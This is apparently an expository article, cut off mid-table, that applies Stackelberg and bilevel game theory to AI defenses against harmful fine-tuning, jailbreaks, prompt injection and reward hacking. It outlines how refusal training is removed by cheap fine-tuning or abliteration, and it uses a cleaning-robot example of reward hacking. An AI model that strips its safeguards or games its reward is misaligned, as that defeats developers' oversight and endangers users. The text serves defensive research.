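# Bilevel and Stackelberg Models of AI Alignment Against Downstream Optimization

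## Choosing a model before others optimize against it

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their designers intend. In much of this work, a developer chooses a model, or a reward for training one, and a person or an algorithm then optimizes with that choice in place, sometimes toward ends the developer would never accept. Researchers describe this situation as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and another responds after seeing the move. They also describe it as a bilevel optimization problem, which expresses the same structure as an optimization problem with the constraint that another variable solves a second optimization problem.

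The leader is the player who moves first and whose choice then stays fixed. The follower is the player who optimizes afterwards. A follower usually has many options, such as which data to train on, which prompts to try and how long to keep going, and these make up its choice set. Its budget is the compute, data, steps or queries it can use. Its best response is the option that best serves its own objective, given the leader's choice. That objective often isn't the reverse of the leader's. A sensible leader works out how the follower would respond to each of the leader's possible choices, then picks the one that turns out best after the follower responds.

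AI developers face this structure when they publish a model's weights, host a model that anyone can prompt, or write a reward for a training algorithm to maximize. The three cases are less alike in practice than in theory.

### Published weights

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. Training sets them. The developer picks a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on some data; for language models it is usually high when the model gives low probability to the text that actually comes next. An algorithm computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small distance the opposite way. One such move is a gradient step. With $\theta$ for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size, or learning rate:

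$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on a smaller, narrower dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to some of the weight matrices, built as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than 1 percent as many. This lets people, including attackers, fine-tune models on modest hardware.

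Before releasing a model, developers usually add refusal training, which fine-tunes the model on examples of declining harmful requests. The learned refusals are stored in the model's weights, and further training can remove them. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) describes an early demonstration in which researchers overrode many of the safety features of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of 20 cents.

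A developer who publishes a model's weights moves first and cannot undo the move. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. OpenAI rolled back the April 2025 update of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing existing copies.

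*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) gives the follower, an attacker, control of nearly everything, including the data, the loss, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates. The attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still generally capable, since a compliant model that produces gibberish is useless. The paper therefore tracks two losses. Harmful loss is the model's average prediction loss on harmful prompts paired with responses that fulfill them, and capability loss is the same quantity on ordinary tasks. The attacker wants both to be low, so a defense succeeds if it keeps either one high.

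In their test attack, Zloczower and colleagues train a LoRA correction on 9,000 harmful pairs for three passes. A real attacker could stop earlier or continue for thirty, and would decide after seeing the released model. The developer has to choose a defense before knowing how many passes the attacker will make.

A follower who only wants a better assistant can undo part of the developer's safety work without trying to. Stanford HAI also reports that fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular and harmless dataset, could weaken a model's safety behavior.

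### A hosted model

If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, the public can only send text and read what comes back. The developer still moves first by training the model, writing the system prompt, and perhaps installing filters on inputs and outputs. The follower then searches over prompts.

Either the user or a third party may be searching for an attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, where the user works against the designer's intent, from prompt injections, where a third party works against the user's intent, for instance by planting instructions in a document that the model will read. Jailbreakers mostly want content that the model should refuse to produce, while prompt injectors want to leak someone's private data or trigger an action in that person's name.

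Nasr and colleagues also distinguish attackers by what they can see. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker may see the model's scores for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), or only the finished text. A member of the public attacking a commercial chatbot usually sees only the finished text, and is in a much weaker position than someone who has the weights.

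The developer also has more control over a hosted model than over published weights. As Casper and colleagues point out, the operator of a hosted model can check who its customers are, monitor for misuse, and patch or withdraw the model. The leader's choice is therefore fixed only until the next update. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) shrinks the time scale to a single conversation. In each round the defender commits to a reply, and the attacker reads it and responds with the next prompt. The leader's move in this game is one reply, whereas a developer that publishes weights commits to an entire model.

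Some hosted models come with a fine-tuning service. Stanford HAI argues that this brings a closed model's risk profile closer to an open model's. The comparison is fair for the attacker's choice set, but unlike a publisher of open weights, a provider that runs the training can still intervene in it.

Evaluators mostly measure a defense by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attacked model gives a harmful answer. A judge, often another language model working from a rubric and sometimes a person, decides which answers count as harmful. Judges make mistakes, and an attack that optimizes against the judge's verdict may find answers that fool the judge without being harmful. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for this reason. Some researchers prefer a graded measure. Zloczower and colleagues, for example, report StrongREJECT, which scores how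 harmful an answer is. Both measures describe the result of one attack with one budget, so a low success rate can mean either a strong defense or a weak attack.

### A reward

Here the follower is a training algorithm, and there may be no adversary. In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose situations are prompts and whose actions are responses. The designer supplies a reward, which is a number for each response, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to increase the expected reward.

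The reward for language models often comes indirectly from people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, a second network whose score predicts which responses people would prefer. Finally, they optimize the first model against that score. Lambert cautions that the score is at best a proxy for what the designers want.

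The designer leads by fixing the reward, and the policy in training follows by maximizing it exactly as written. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy scores well on the reward but does worse at what the designer wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a cleaning robot. Suppose a house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the reward counts only the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 point of reward and gives the owner 1 point of value. Training on this reward favors it over a robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, which earns no reward but gives the owner 2 points of value.

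Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Whether an incomplete reward allows such a reversal depends on what it leaves out. In this house, no reversal is possible if the reward counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen.

Designers have a standard way of holding the follower back. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective:

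$$J(\pi) = \bar{r}(\pi) - \beta\, \bar{D}(\pi, \pi_0)$$

Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest $J$. Here $\bar{r}(\pi)$ is the reward model's average score for the policy's responses to a set of prompts, and $\bar{D}(\pi, \pi_0)$ is the average KL divergence, over the same prompts, between the policy and a reference policy $\pi_0$, often the model as it was before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how heavily $J$ penalizes this movement. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_0$, where the reward model's scores are more trustworthy, and leaves it less room to exploit the reward model's errors.

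The KL penalty is optional, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training recipes leave it out. Still, the designer can add this penalty to the follower's own objective, which leaders in the other cases cannot do. For example, nobody can make a stranger with a downloaded model add a KL penalty to an attack.

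### From rival firms to foundation models

The idea comes from the study of competition between companies. In *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (1934, English translation 2011), the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg revisited Antoine Augustin Cournot's and Joseph Bertrand's work on duopoly, a market with two sellers. In what is now called the Stackelberg model, a leading firm commits first and the other firm responds to what it sees. The leader can profit from moving first because it takes the rival's response into account when it chooses.

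Machine learning researchers came to this problem through spam filtering. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed that deploying a spam filter changes the mail it receives, because spammers rewrite their messages to get past it. They modeled this as a game between a classifier and an adversary who incurs a penalty for each change to a message, since an advertisement that is disguised too heavily stops selling anything. They considered looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, but gave up on it as a general method because the number of available actions was extremely large and the theory assumed optimal play, which a real opponent would probably not achieve.

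They instead used a simpler construction. The classifier starts out as if no adversary existed, the adversary responds optimally to that classifier, and the classifier then responds optimally to that adversary. The final classifier doesn't account for what the adversary will do next. The construction also assumed that both sides knew all the relevant parameters. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption that an attacker has perfect knowledge unrealistic, and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to attack it by reverse engineering it.

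*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) treats the learner who builds a mail filter as the leader. The learner commits to a model, and the sender, after seeing it, transforms future mail at a cost that grows with the size of the change. Brückner and Scheffer write this as a bilevel problem, with the learner's costs on the upper level and the sender's on the lower.

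They argued for this order of moves because a spammer can learn about the filter by running test messages through it. Nash play is safe for the learner only if, among other things, the sender knows nothing about the filter before acting. They also objected to treating every such contest as zero-sum, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A fraudster wants money from stolen account details, which is not the exact opposite of an email provider's wish to catch spam without blocking real mail. A filter designed for a sender who wants only to harm the provider can therefore work less well against the senders it actually faces.

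The attacker can also be the leader, for example by adding corrupted examples to a training set before the developer trains on it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) model this case in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They consider either order of moves realistic, depending on whether the defender is aware of the threat, and find that the order significantly affects the results.

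*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), first circulated in November 2022, applied the same structure to foundation models, the large pretrained models that others adapt to many tasks. It contains the earliest of the fifteen defenses against harmful fine-tuning that Zloczower and colleagues survey. Henderson and colleagues use the term "bi-level" rather than "Stackelberg", but the developer still moves first, by releasing a model. An adversary then searches a set of adaptation procedures for the one that performs best on a harmful task, and the size of that set represents the adversary's resources. Their method, MLAC, trains the model against simulated fine-tuning so that an adversary would do about as well starting from scratch.

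*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) explicitly models abliteration as a Stackelberg game. In abliteration, an attacker edits a model's weights to remove refusals. The defender first commits to a change in the weights. The attacker then observes the resulting model and chooses from a list of attacks, weighing the harmful compliance each would gain against the resources it requires and any drop in capability below a threshold.

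### What the model takes for granted

This reasoning assumes that the leader's choice stays fixed while the follower works, and that the follower can see that choice. It also assumes that the follower finds its best response, or something close to it. The leader must know in advance what the follower wants and can do, so that it can predict that response.

Published weights fit the first two conditions about as well as any real case does, but the developer has to guess the attacker's choice set. A hosted model partly reverses this, because the developer can watch attackers and change the model, while an attacker who sees only text has to discover the leader's move by probing. With a reward, the designer knows the follower's objective exactly, having written it, but training may not find the best response. Skalse and colleagues do not assume that it does, because reinforcement learning often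 settles on policies that are not optimal, and a better optimizer can bring sudden changes in behavior. A designer who sees the reward being hacked may also rewrite it, and then it is no longer obvious who is leading. Which of these assumptions does each case satisfy, and how much of a defense's guarantee remains when one of them fails?

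## Stackelberg, Nash and worst-case solutions, and what they assume

"Anticipating the follower" can mean several different calculations, and a broken assumption damages some of them more than others. A game with two actions on each side is enough to tell them apart. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
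| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) uses this game to show the value of commitment. One can read the game as von Stackelberg's duopoly, where U and L are ordinary output, D is a large output by the leader, and R is a cutback by the follower.

If both sides choose simultaneously, the leader plays U, because U gives it a higher payoff than D in either column. The follower can work this out and plays L, its better response to U. The outcome (U, L) gives each side a payoff of 1 and is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Now suppose the leader commits openly before the follower chooses. The follower still responds to U with L, but it responds to D with R, which gives the leader 2. The leader therefore commits to D, an action it would never choose in simultaneous play.

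### The definitions

Let $x$ be the leader's choice from its choice set $X$, and $y$ the follower's choice from $Y$. The leader's payoff is $F(x,y)$ and the follower's is $f(x,y)$. (For a developer who works with losses, a payoff is a loss with its sign reversed.) The follower's best-response set contains every choice that serves it as well as possible once $x$ is fixed:

$$BR(x) = \arg\max_{y \in Y} f(x,y)$$

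The leader's bilevel problem is then

$$\max_{x \in X} F(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y \in BR(x)$$

This is a complete problem only if the follower has a single best response to each $x$. If it has several, they are equally good for the follower but may be very unequal for the leader, who has to assume something about which one it will face. The optimistic solution assumes that ties break in the leader's favor, and the pessimistic solution assumes the opposite:

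$$\text{optimistic: } \max_{x \in X}\, \max_{y \in BR(x)} F(x,y) \qquad\quad \text{pessimistic: } \max_{x \in X}\, \min_{y \in BR(x)} F(x,y)$$

A worst-case solution ignores the follower's preferences altogether:

$$\max_{x \in X}\, \min_{y \in Y} F(x,y)$$

A pessimistic leader guards against the worst of the follower's best responses, while a worst-case leader guards against any move the follower could make. In the game above, R is the follower's only best response to D, so a pessimistic leader plays D and gets 2. A worst-case leader plays U, which secures 1, because L would leave it with 0 after D. It gives up half its payoff to guard against a move the follower has no reason to make, but it doesn't need to know what the follower wants.

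In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so a Nash player compares rows with the column held fixed. A Stackelberg leader accounts for how the column changes with the row, and D can come out ahead only because of this.

In a zero-sum game, $f = -F$, so every best response of the follower is as bad for the leader as possible. The optimistic, pessimistic and worst-case solutions are therefore the same.

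The follower's budget enters through $Y$, since more compute or more queries give it more choices. In a zero-sum game a larger $Y$ can only hurt the leader, so preparing for a very capable follower is cautious. This isn't true in general. If the follower above could play only L, the leader's best choice would be U, worth 1. A leader who expected the follower to be capable of R as well would play D and get 0.

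A published model usually has many followers at once. For this case, *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) redefines $BR(x)$ as the set of Nash equilibria that the followers can reach among themselves after the leader moves. In the paper's example, a government sets a tax rate and companies then compete under it. The main analysis breaks ties in the leader's favor.

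### Committing to odds

The leader can do better than 2 by committing to a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. Suppose the follower learns these probabilities but not the result of the draw, and let $p$ be the probability of D. The follower expects $p$ from R and $1-p$ from L, so it plays R if $p$ is above one half. The leader expects $3-p$ when the follower plays R and $1-p$ when it plays L. The leader therefore wants $p$ to be as low as possible while the follower still plays R.

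That puts the leader exactly at the tie, where an even mix gets it 2.5 if the follower chooses R and 0.5 if the follower chooses L. The optimistic solution is the even mix. A pessimistic leader has to make the follower strictly prefer R, for instance by playing D 51 percent of the time for a payoff of 2.49, or 50.1 percent for 2.499. No mix is best for this leader, because it can always do slightly better by moving closer to the even mix.

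| Solution | The leader's choice | The leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | U | at least 1 |
| Nash | U | 1 |
| Stackelberg, single action | D | 2 |
| Stackelberg, optimistic mix | U and D equally often | 2.5 |
| Stackelberg, pessimistic mix | D slightly more than half the time | just under 2.5 |

The commitment that earns the leader the last 0.49 of payoff is less reliable. At 51 percent, a follower who plays L by mistake loses only 0.02, while the leader loses 2. If the leader always plays D, the follower loses 1 by the same mistake, so it has a much stronger reason to be careful. The best commitment here leaves the follower nearly indifferent between its actions, which is when its behavior is hardest to predict.

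von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that this kind of commitment is advantageous in two-player games generally. Taken as a set, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as its payoffs in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game, and also in its correlated equilibria, where a shared signaling device privately recommends an action to each player. The basic reason is simple. The leader can always commit to the strategy it uses in a Nash equilibrium, and whatever the follower was doing there is still a best response. If ties break kindly, the leader is at least as well off as before. With three or more players, von Stengel and Zamir find that most of their conclusions no longer hold.

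Commitment to a single action has no such guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, an example in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, a player who commits to rock loses to an opponent who sees the commitment and plays paper, but a player who commits to playing each action with equal probability is no worse off than without commitment.

In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a fast method for finding the leader's best mix in a finite game. For each follower action, it finds the leader's best mix among those that make that action a best response. Each search is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The game above requires two linear programs, one for L and one for R. The leader can get at most 1 by inducing L and 2.5 by inducing R, so it induces R. The method needs a finite list of follower actions, which nobody has for fine-tuning attacks.

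The gain from mixing also depends on the follower not seeing which action the leader draws. A follower that sees the action plays L after U, which gives the leader 1, and R after D, which gives the leader 2. As Conitzer points out, no mixed strategy can then do better than committing to D.

### Ties that break against the leader

Whether to assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour or against it depends on who the follower is. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, train classifiers to detect spam and fake reviews written by an adversary, the follower, who has already seen the classifier. They see no reason to expect this adversary to cooperate, so the learner assumes that the adversary will choose, among its best responses, the one that is worst for the learner. They find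 the optimistic assumption more reasonable when an attacker corrupts the training data first and the learner is the follower, since the learner isn't trying to harm anyone.

In their model the adversary picks a probability distribution $q$ and draws its messages from it. The learner's loss $\mathcal{L}$ covers both ordinary data and these messages, while the adversary's loss $\ell$ measures how badly its messages do at fooling the classifier. With $w$ for the classifier's weights, the learner's problem is

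$$\min_{w}\, \max_{q \in S(w)} \mathcal{L}(w,q), \qquad S(w) = \arg\min_{q}\, \ell(w,q)$$

The spammer's loss and the learner's loss can rank messages differently. Two rewrites of an advertisement might work equally well for the spammer while one raises the learner's loss much more than the other. Brückner and Scheffer's earlier model ruled this out because its convex loss and quadratic penalty for changing a message gave the adversary only one best response.

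Benfield and colleagues drop both the convexity and uniqueness assumptions, and report more accurate predictions on later spam and fake reviews than the earlier model gives. But they also changed the text representation and the solution method, so the improvement can't all be credited to the treatment of ties.

### Two defenses and two attacks

The order of moves can matter in a zero-sum game too. Suppose a developer has two possible defenses and an attacker has two attacks, and each attack always beats one defense and never the other. The entries below are the attacker's chance of success, which the attacker wants to raise and the developer to lower:

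| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| **Defense 1** | 1 | 0 |
| **Defense 2** | 0 | 1 |

When each side can commit only to a single action, whoever moves second wins in this game. If the developer openly chooses a defense first, the attacker picks the matching attack and always succeeds, but if the attacker has to commit first, the developer picks the other defense and the attack always fails.

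Now let the developer flip a fair coin in secret. Either attack then works half the time, even if the attacker knows that the coin is fair. By flipping a coin of its own, the attacker can also make sure of succeeding half the time. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Write $s(P,Q)$ for the attacker's chance of success when the developer uses odds $P$ and the attacker uses odds $Q$. Then

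$$\min_{P} \max_{Q}\, s(P,Q) = \max_{Q} \min_{P}\, s(P,Q)$$

Here both sides equal one half. So if both players can randomize and hide their draws, it doesn't matter who reveals their odds first. In these games the Stackelberg and Nash strategies are the same.

If a developer flips the coin and then publishes the resulting weights, the attacker can inspect the model to learn the outcome, or try both attacks on a private copy, and its success rate returns to 1. Secret randomization can protect a hosted model, because the operator can make a new draw for each request, but the guarantee of one half applies only to a single attempt. An attacker who needs only one success gets it with probability 3/4 in two independent attempts, and with probability above 99.9 percent in ten. If the operator keeps the same draw for a whole session, the attacker can succeed within two attempts by trying A and then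 B.

Some general-sum games have a weaker version of this property. In a security game, a defender assigns resources such as guards to targets, and an attacker chooses one target. The defender prefers any given target to be covered and the attacker prefers it uncovered, but they can disagree about which targets are valuable. Conitzer cites a 2011 result by Korzhyk and colleagues that if a resource that can protect a group of targets can also protect any part of that group, every Stackelberg mix for the defender is also a Nash strategy. The defender can then use the same mix whether or not the attacker watches first. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) adds that without this condition, the defender's equilibrium strategy in a larger sequential game may be neither a Stackelberg nor a Nash strategy of the original. A change to a language model's weights can affect its response to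 many attacks at once, and there is little reason to expect that the effect could be limited to any chosen part of that group, as the condition requires.

### Neural networks and nearby solutions

The minimax theorem requires either that players can randomize over their actions or that the payoff is convex in the minimizing player's choice and concave in the maximizing player's choice. A developer who publishes weights releases a single network rather than randomizing over several, and the network's loss generally has neither the required convexity nor the required concavity.

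A game can have a Stackelberg solution even when no pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium. In one example, a defender picks a number $w$ to minimize the loss $(w-a)^2$ and an attacker picks $a$ to maximize it, with both numbers between −1 and 1. If the defender goes first, its Stackelberg solution is $w = 0$, the attacker then picks −1 or 1, and the loss is 1. If the attacker goes first, the defender copies its number and the loss is 0. No pair of numbers is a Nash equilibrium, because the defender would change $w$ if the numbers differed and the attacker would change $a$ if they matched.

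Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, find the same pattern in real classifiers. Their attacker makes small changes to an input so that the network mislabels it. They note that previous proofs of a Nash equilibrium let the players choose from convex sets of probability distributions or from very general functions, but no Nash equilibrium exists for networks of a fixed width and depth. They prove that a Stackelberg solution does exist with the classifier as leader. For one common loss, the classifier in this solution has the highest accuracy under attack of any network with the same structure. Adversarial training, which trains the network on the most damaging version of each input, aims for the same solution. With a finite dataset, the classifier's equilibrium loss is higher when the classifier leads than when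 the attacker does.

The proof is about the best possible network under the most damaging possible change, and training may find neither. Gradient methods take small steps and can stop where no small step helps. In the toy game, if the defender is at $w = 0.5$ and the attacker starts at $a = 0.8$, the attacker climbs to $a = 1$, for a loss of 0.25, although $a = -1$ would give 2.25. A defender who mistook $a = 1$ for the attacker's best response would move $w$ toward 1, where the worst-case loss is 4.

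Chi Jin, Praneeth Netrapalli and Michael Jordan argued in *What Is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2020) that adversarial training is a sequential game whose local solutions should respect the order of moves. Most earlier work had used local Nash equilibria, where neither player gains from a small change while the other's strategy stays fixed. At Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan's "local minimax" point, the follower can't improve by a small change, and the leader can't improve by a small change once the follower has made its own nearby adjustment. This better describes what a defender seeks during training, but it doesn't rule out a much stronger attack further away.

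### Commitment seen through noise

The Stackelberg solution also assumes that the follower sees the leader's choice. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) argued that even a slight error in what the follower sees eliminates the first-mover advantage. Bagwell's example is the U/D game above, except for constants added to the payoffs that don't affect either player's choices. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) reproduces the original payoffs.

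Suppose the follower misreads the leader's action 1 percent of the time. If the leader always played D in equilibrium, the follower would know this, so it would treat any sighting of U as a misreading and play R anyway. The leader could then switch to U and collect 3, so this can't be an equilibrium. Always playing U is an equilibrium, because the follower dismisses any sighting of D as an error and plays L, which leaves the leader no reason to change. It is the only equilibrium without randomization, and it gives the leader 1, as if the follower had seen nothing. The same argument holds for an error rate of one in a billion.

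With perfect observation, the follower could not credibly ignore D in this way, because subgame perfection requires an optimal response to every possible earlier move.

The reply came from van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*. They showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. With those allowed, the game always has an equilibrium close to the Stackelberg solution when the noise is small. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give its formulas. With an error rate $\varepsilon$, the leader plays D with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The follower always plays R after seeing D, and after seeing U it plays R with probability

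$$\frac{1-4\varepsilon}{2-4\varepsilon}$$

This works because the leader now occasionally plays U. When the follower sees U, it is equally likely to be a real U or a misread D, so the follower is indifferent between its two actions. The follower can therefore punish an apparent U with L about half the time, just often enough to remove the leader's gain from cheating. The leader gets about 1.99 at an error rate of 1 percent and about 1.88 at 10 percent. Turocy calculates that such an equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time, and at that limit the leader still gets 1.5.

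Bagwell's equilibrium still exists, though, as does a third in which the leader rarely plays D. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the one near the Stackelberg solution. Huck and Müller tested which one people play. Economics students in Berlin played a rescaled version of the game for money, with 20 leaders and 20 followers at each noise level and a new opponent in each of five rounds. At 1 percent noise, the number of leaders who chose the commitment action rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. At 10 percent it rose from 7 to 14. Without noise it went from 15 to 14, which Huck and Müller attributed mostly to boredom.

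These results favor van Damme and Hurkens, at least for players with practice. The students also knew the payoffs and the error rate exactly, unlike someone probing a commercial chatbot.

Later work has found cases where commitment keeps its value and cases where it doesn't. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that, barring special coincidences in the payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the noiseless game survives small noise, even with many players. But according to *The Fragility of Commitment*, commitment loses its value in many standard games if the follower has to pay even a small cost to observe the leader's action. A follower who is already sure what the leader will do has no reason to pay, and if the follower won't check, the leader has no reason to keep its commitment. Allowing for imperfectly rational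 players restores the value of commitment. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds an equilibrium that fully preserves this value in contests where the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy.

None of this hurts a defender in a zero-sum game, because a follower who sees less has fewer ways to respond, so the leader does at least as well as under perfect observation. Imperfect observation is also not an issue when attackers download a model's weights, since they then have an exact copy of the leader's choice. Bagwell's argument seems most relevant to a company that says its hosted model has an expensive safeguard, when outsiders can check that claim only by costly testing. If everyone trusts the company and nobody tests, it can save money by dropping the safeguard.

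### Six assumptions

The Stackelberg solution rests on six assumptions, and the two games show what it costs the leader when they fail.

- *Commitment*: the leader can't change its choice later. If the leader in the U/D game only promises to play D, it can always gain 1 by switching to U. The follower expects this and plays L, so the leader gets 1 instead of 2. Commitment can also be partial. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, in *The Limits of Commitment*, study leaders who can commit only to a set of actions. If those sets divide the leader's options into separate intervals, its payoff lies between what it would get with no commitment and with full commitment.

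- *Observation*: the follower sees the leader's choice before responding. For a leader who randomizes, this means that the follower sees the odds but not the draw. In the two-defense game, an attacker who also sees the draw succeeds every time instead of half the time.

- *Known choice set*: the leader knows every action that the follower's skills and budget allow. If the attacker has a third attack that beats both defenses, flipping a coin between them achieves nothing.

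- *Best response*: the follower finds one of its best responses and uses it. In a zero-sum game, a follower who falls short can only help a leader who has prepared for the worst. In the U/D game, a follower who mistakenly plays L after D costs the leader 2.

- *Known payoffs*: the leader knows what the follower wants. Suppose the leader plays D 51 percent of the time, but the follower values the outcome U, L at 1.1 rather than 1. The follower now prefers L, and the leader gets 0.49 instead of 2.49.

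- *Tie-breaking*: the leader knows how the follower chooses between equally good responses. With an even mix in the U/D game, this is the difference between 2.5 and 0.5. In a zero-sum game the leader can do without this assumption, because all of the follower's best responses cost it the same.

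## Computing how an attacker will respond to a change in weights

In a two-by-two game, the leader can check the follower's response to each row and pick the best row, but a model with billions of weights has too many possible settings for a developer to check them all. The developer has to improve the model in small steps, as in ordinary training, and for each step needs to know how a small change in the released weights would change the model an attacker ends up with.

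### The hypergradient

Let $x$ be the weights the developer releases and $y$ the weights the attacker has after fine-tuning. Both sides now minimize losses. The developer's loss $F(x,y)$ might combine the released model's errors on ordinary tasks with the harmfulness of the attacked model, and the attacker's loss is $f(x,y)$. If $y^*(x)$ is the attacker's best response, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dF}{dx} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x} + \left(\frac{dy^*}{dx}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}$$

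The hypergradient is the gradient of the leader's objective, including the effect of the leader's choice on the follower's response. The hard part to compute is the response Jacobian, $dy^*/dx$. Its entries measure how much each of the attacker's final weights changes when a released weight changes slightly.

Implicit differentiation finds this matrix from the attack's endpoint alone. At a minimum of the attacker's loss, the gradient $\partial f/\partial y$ is zero. If that stays true as $x$ changes, the derivative of this gradient with respect to $x$ must be zero as well:

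$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial y\,\partial x} + \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial y^2}\,\frac{dy^*}{dx} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{dy^*}{dx} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial y^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial y\,\partial x}$$

The matrix $\partial^2 f/\partial y^2$, called the Hessian, describes how the attacker's loss curves around the endpoint. The formula works only if the attacker has reached a minimum, that minimum moves smoothly with $x$, and the Hessian is invertible. Methods of this kind therefore usually assume that the follower's loss is strongly convex, as *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) points out. A strongly convex loss curves upward in every direction by at least some fixed amount, so it has exactly one minimum.

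Large networks usually have more weights than their training data can determine. Suppose an attacker has two weights and the loss $(y_1+y_2-x)^2$. Every pair that sums to $x$ is optimal. If $x$ rises by 1, the attacker could raise $y_1$ by 1, raise $y_2$ by 1, or raise each by 1/2, and a developer whose loss depends only on $y_1$ would compute a different hypergradient in each case. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine et al., 2022) describes the general problem, in which the Hessian has no inverse and infinitely many Jacobians satisfy the equation. The paper adopts the smallest one by convention, which in this example is the even split, but an attacker may respond differently.

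Size is less of an obstacle than it looks. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 quintillion entries, but an iterative solver only needs the product of the Hessian with one vector at a time. One way to estimate such a product is to compute the gradient at two nearby points:

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial y^2}\,v \approx \frac{\nabla f(y+\epsilon v)-\nabla f(y)}{\epsilon}$$

Wang, Zhu and Wang (*Self-Destructive Language Models*, 2025) use this kind of estimate in a defense that pushes the gradients on harmful and ordinary data in opposite directions. They prove that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$. However, a very small $\epsilon$ can make the subtraction numerically unstable.

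### An attack on a single weight

In many bilevel problems the leader's choice changes the follower's loss, but in a fine-tuning attack the released weights $x$ only set the starting point. The attacker's loss $f$ depends on the model's current weights $y$, regardless of where training started, so $\partial^2 f/\partial y\,\partial x$ is zero, and so is the response Jacobian. If the loss has a single minimum and the attacker trains until reaching it, the developer's choice of weights does not affect the attacker's final weights.

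A model with one weight shows how this influence fades. The developer releases the weight $w$, and the attacker takes $K$ gradient steps on the loss $\tfrac{c}{2}(y-h)^2$, where $h$ is the harmful optimum and $c$ is the curvature. Each step subtracts $\eta c\,(y-h)$. If the step size times the curvature, $\eta c$, is 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to $h$, so

$$y_K = h + 0.9^K (w-h), \qquad \frac{dy_K}{dw} = 0.9^K$$

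| Attack steps $K$ | Sensitivity of the endpoint to $w$ | Starting distance that leaves the attacker 1 unit from $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
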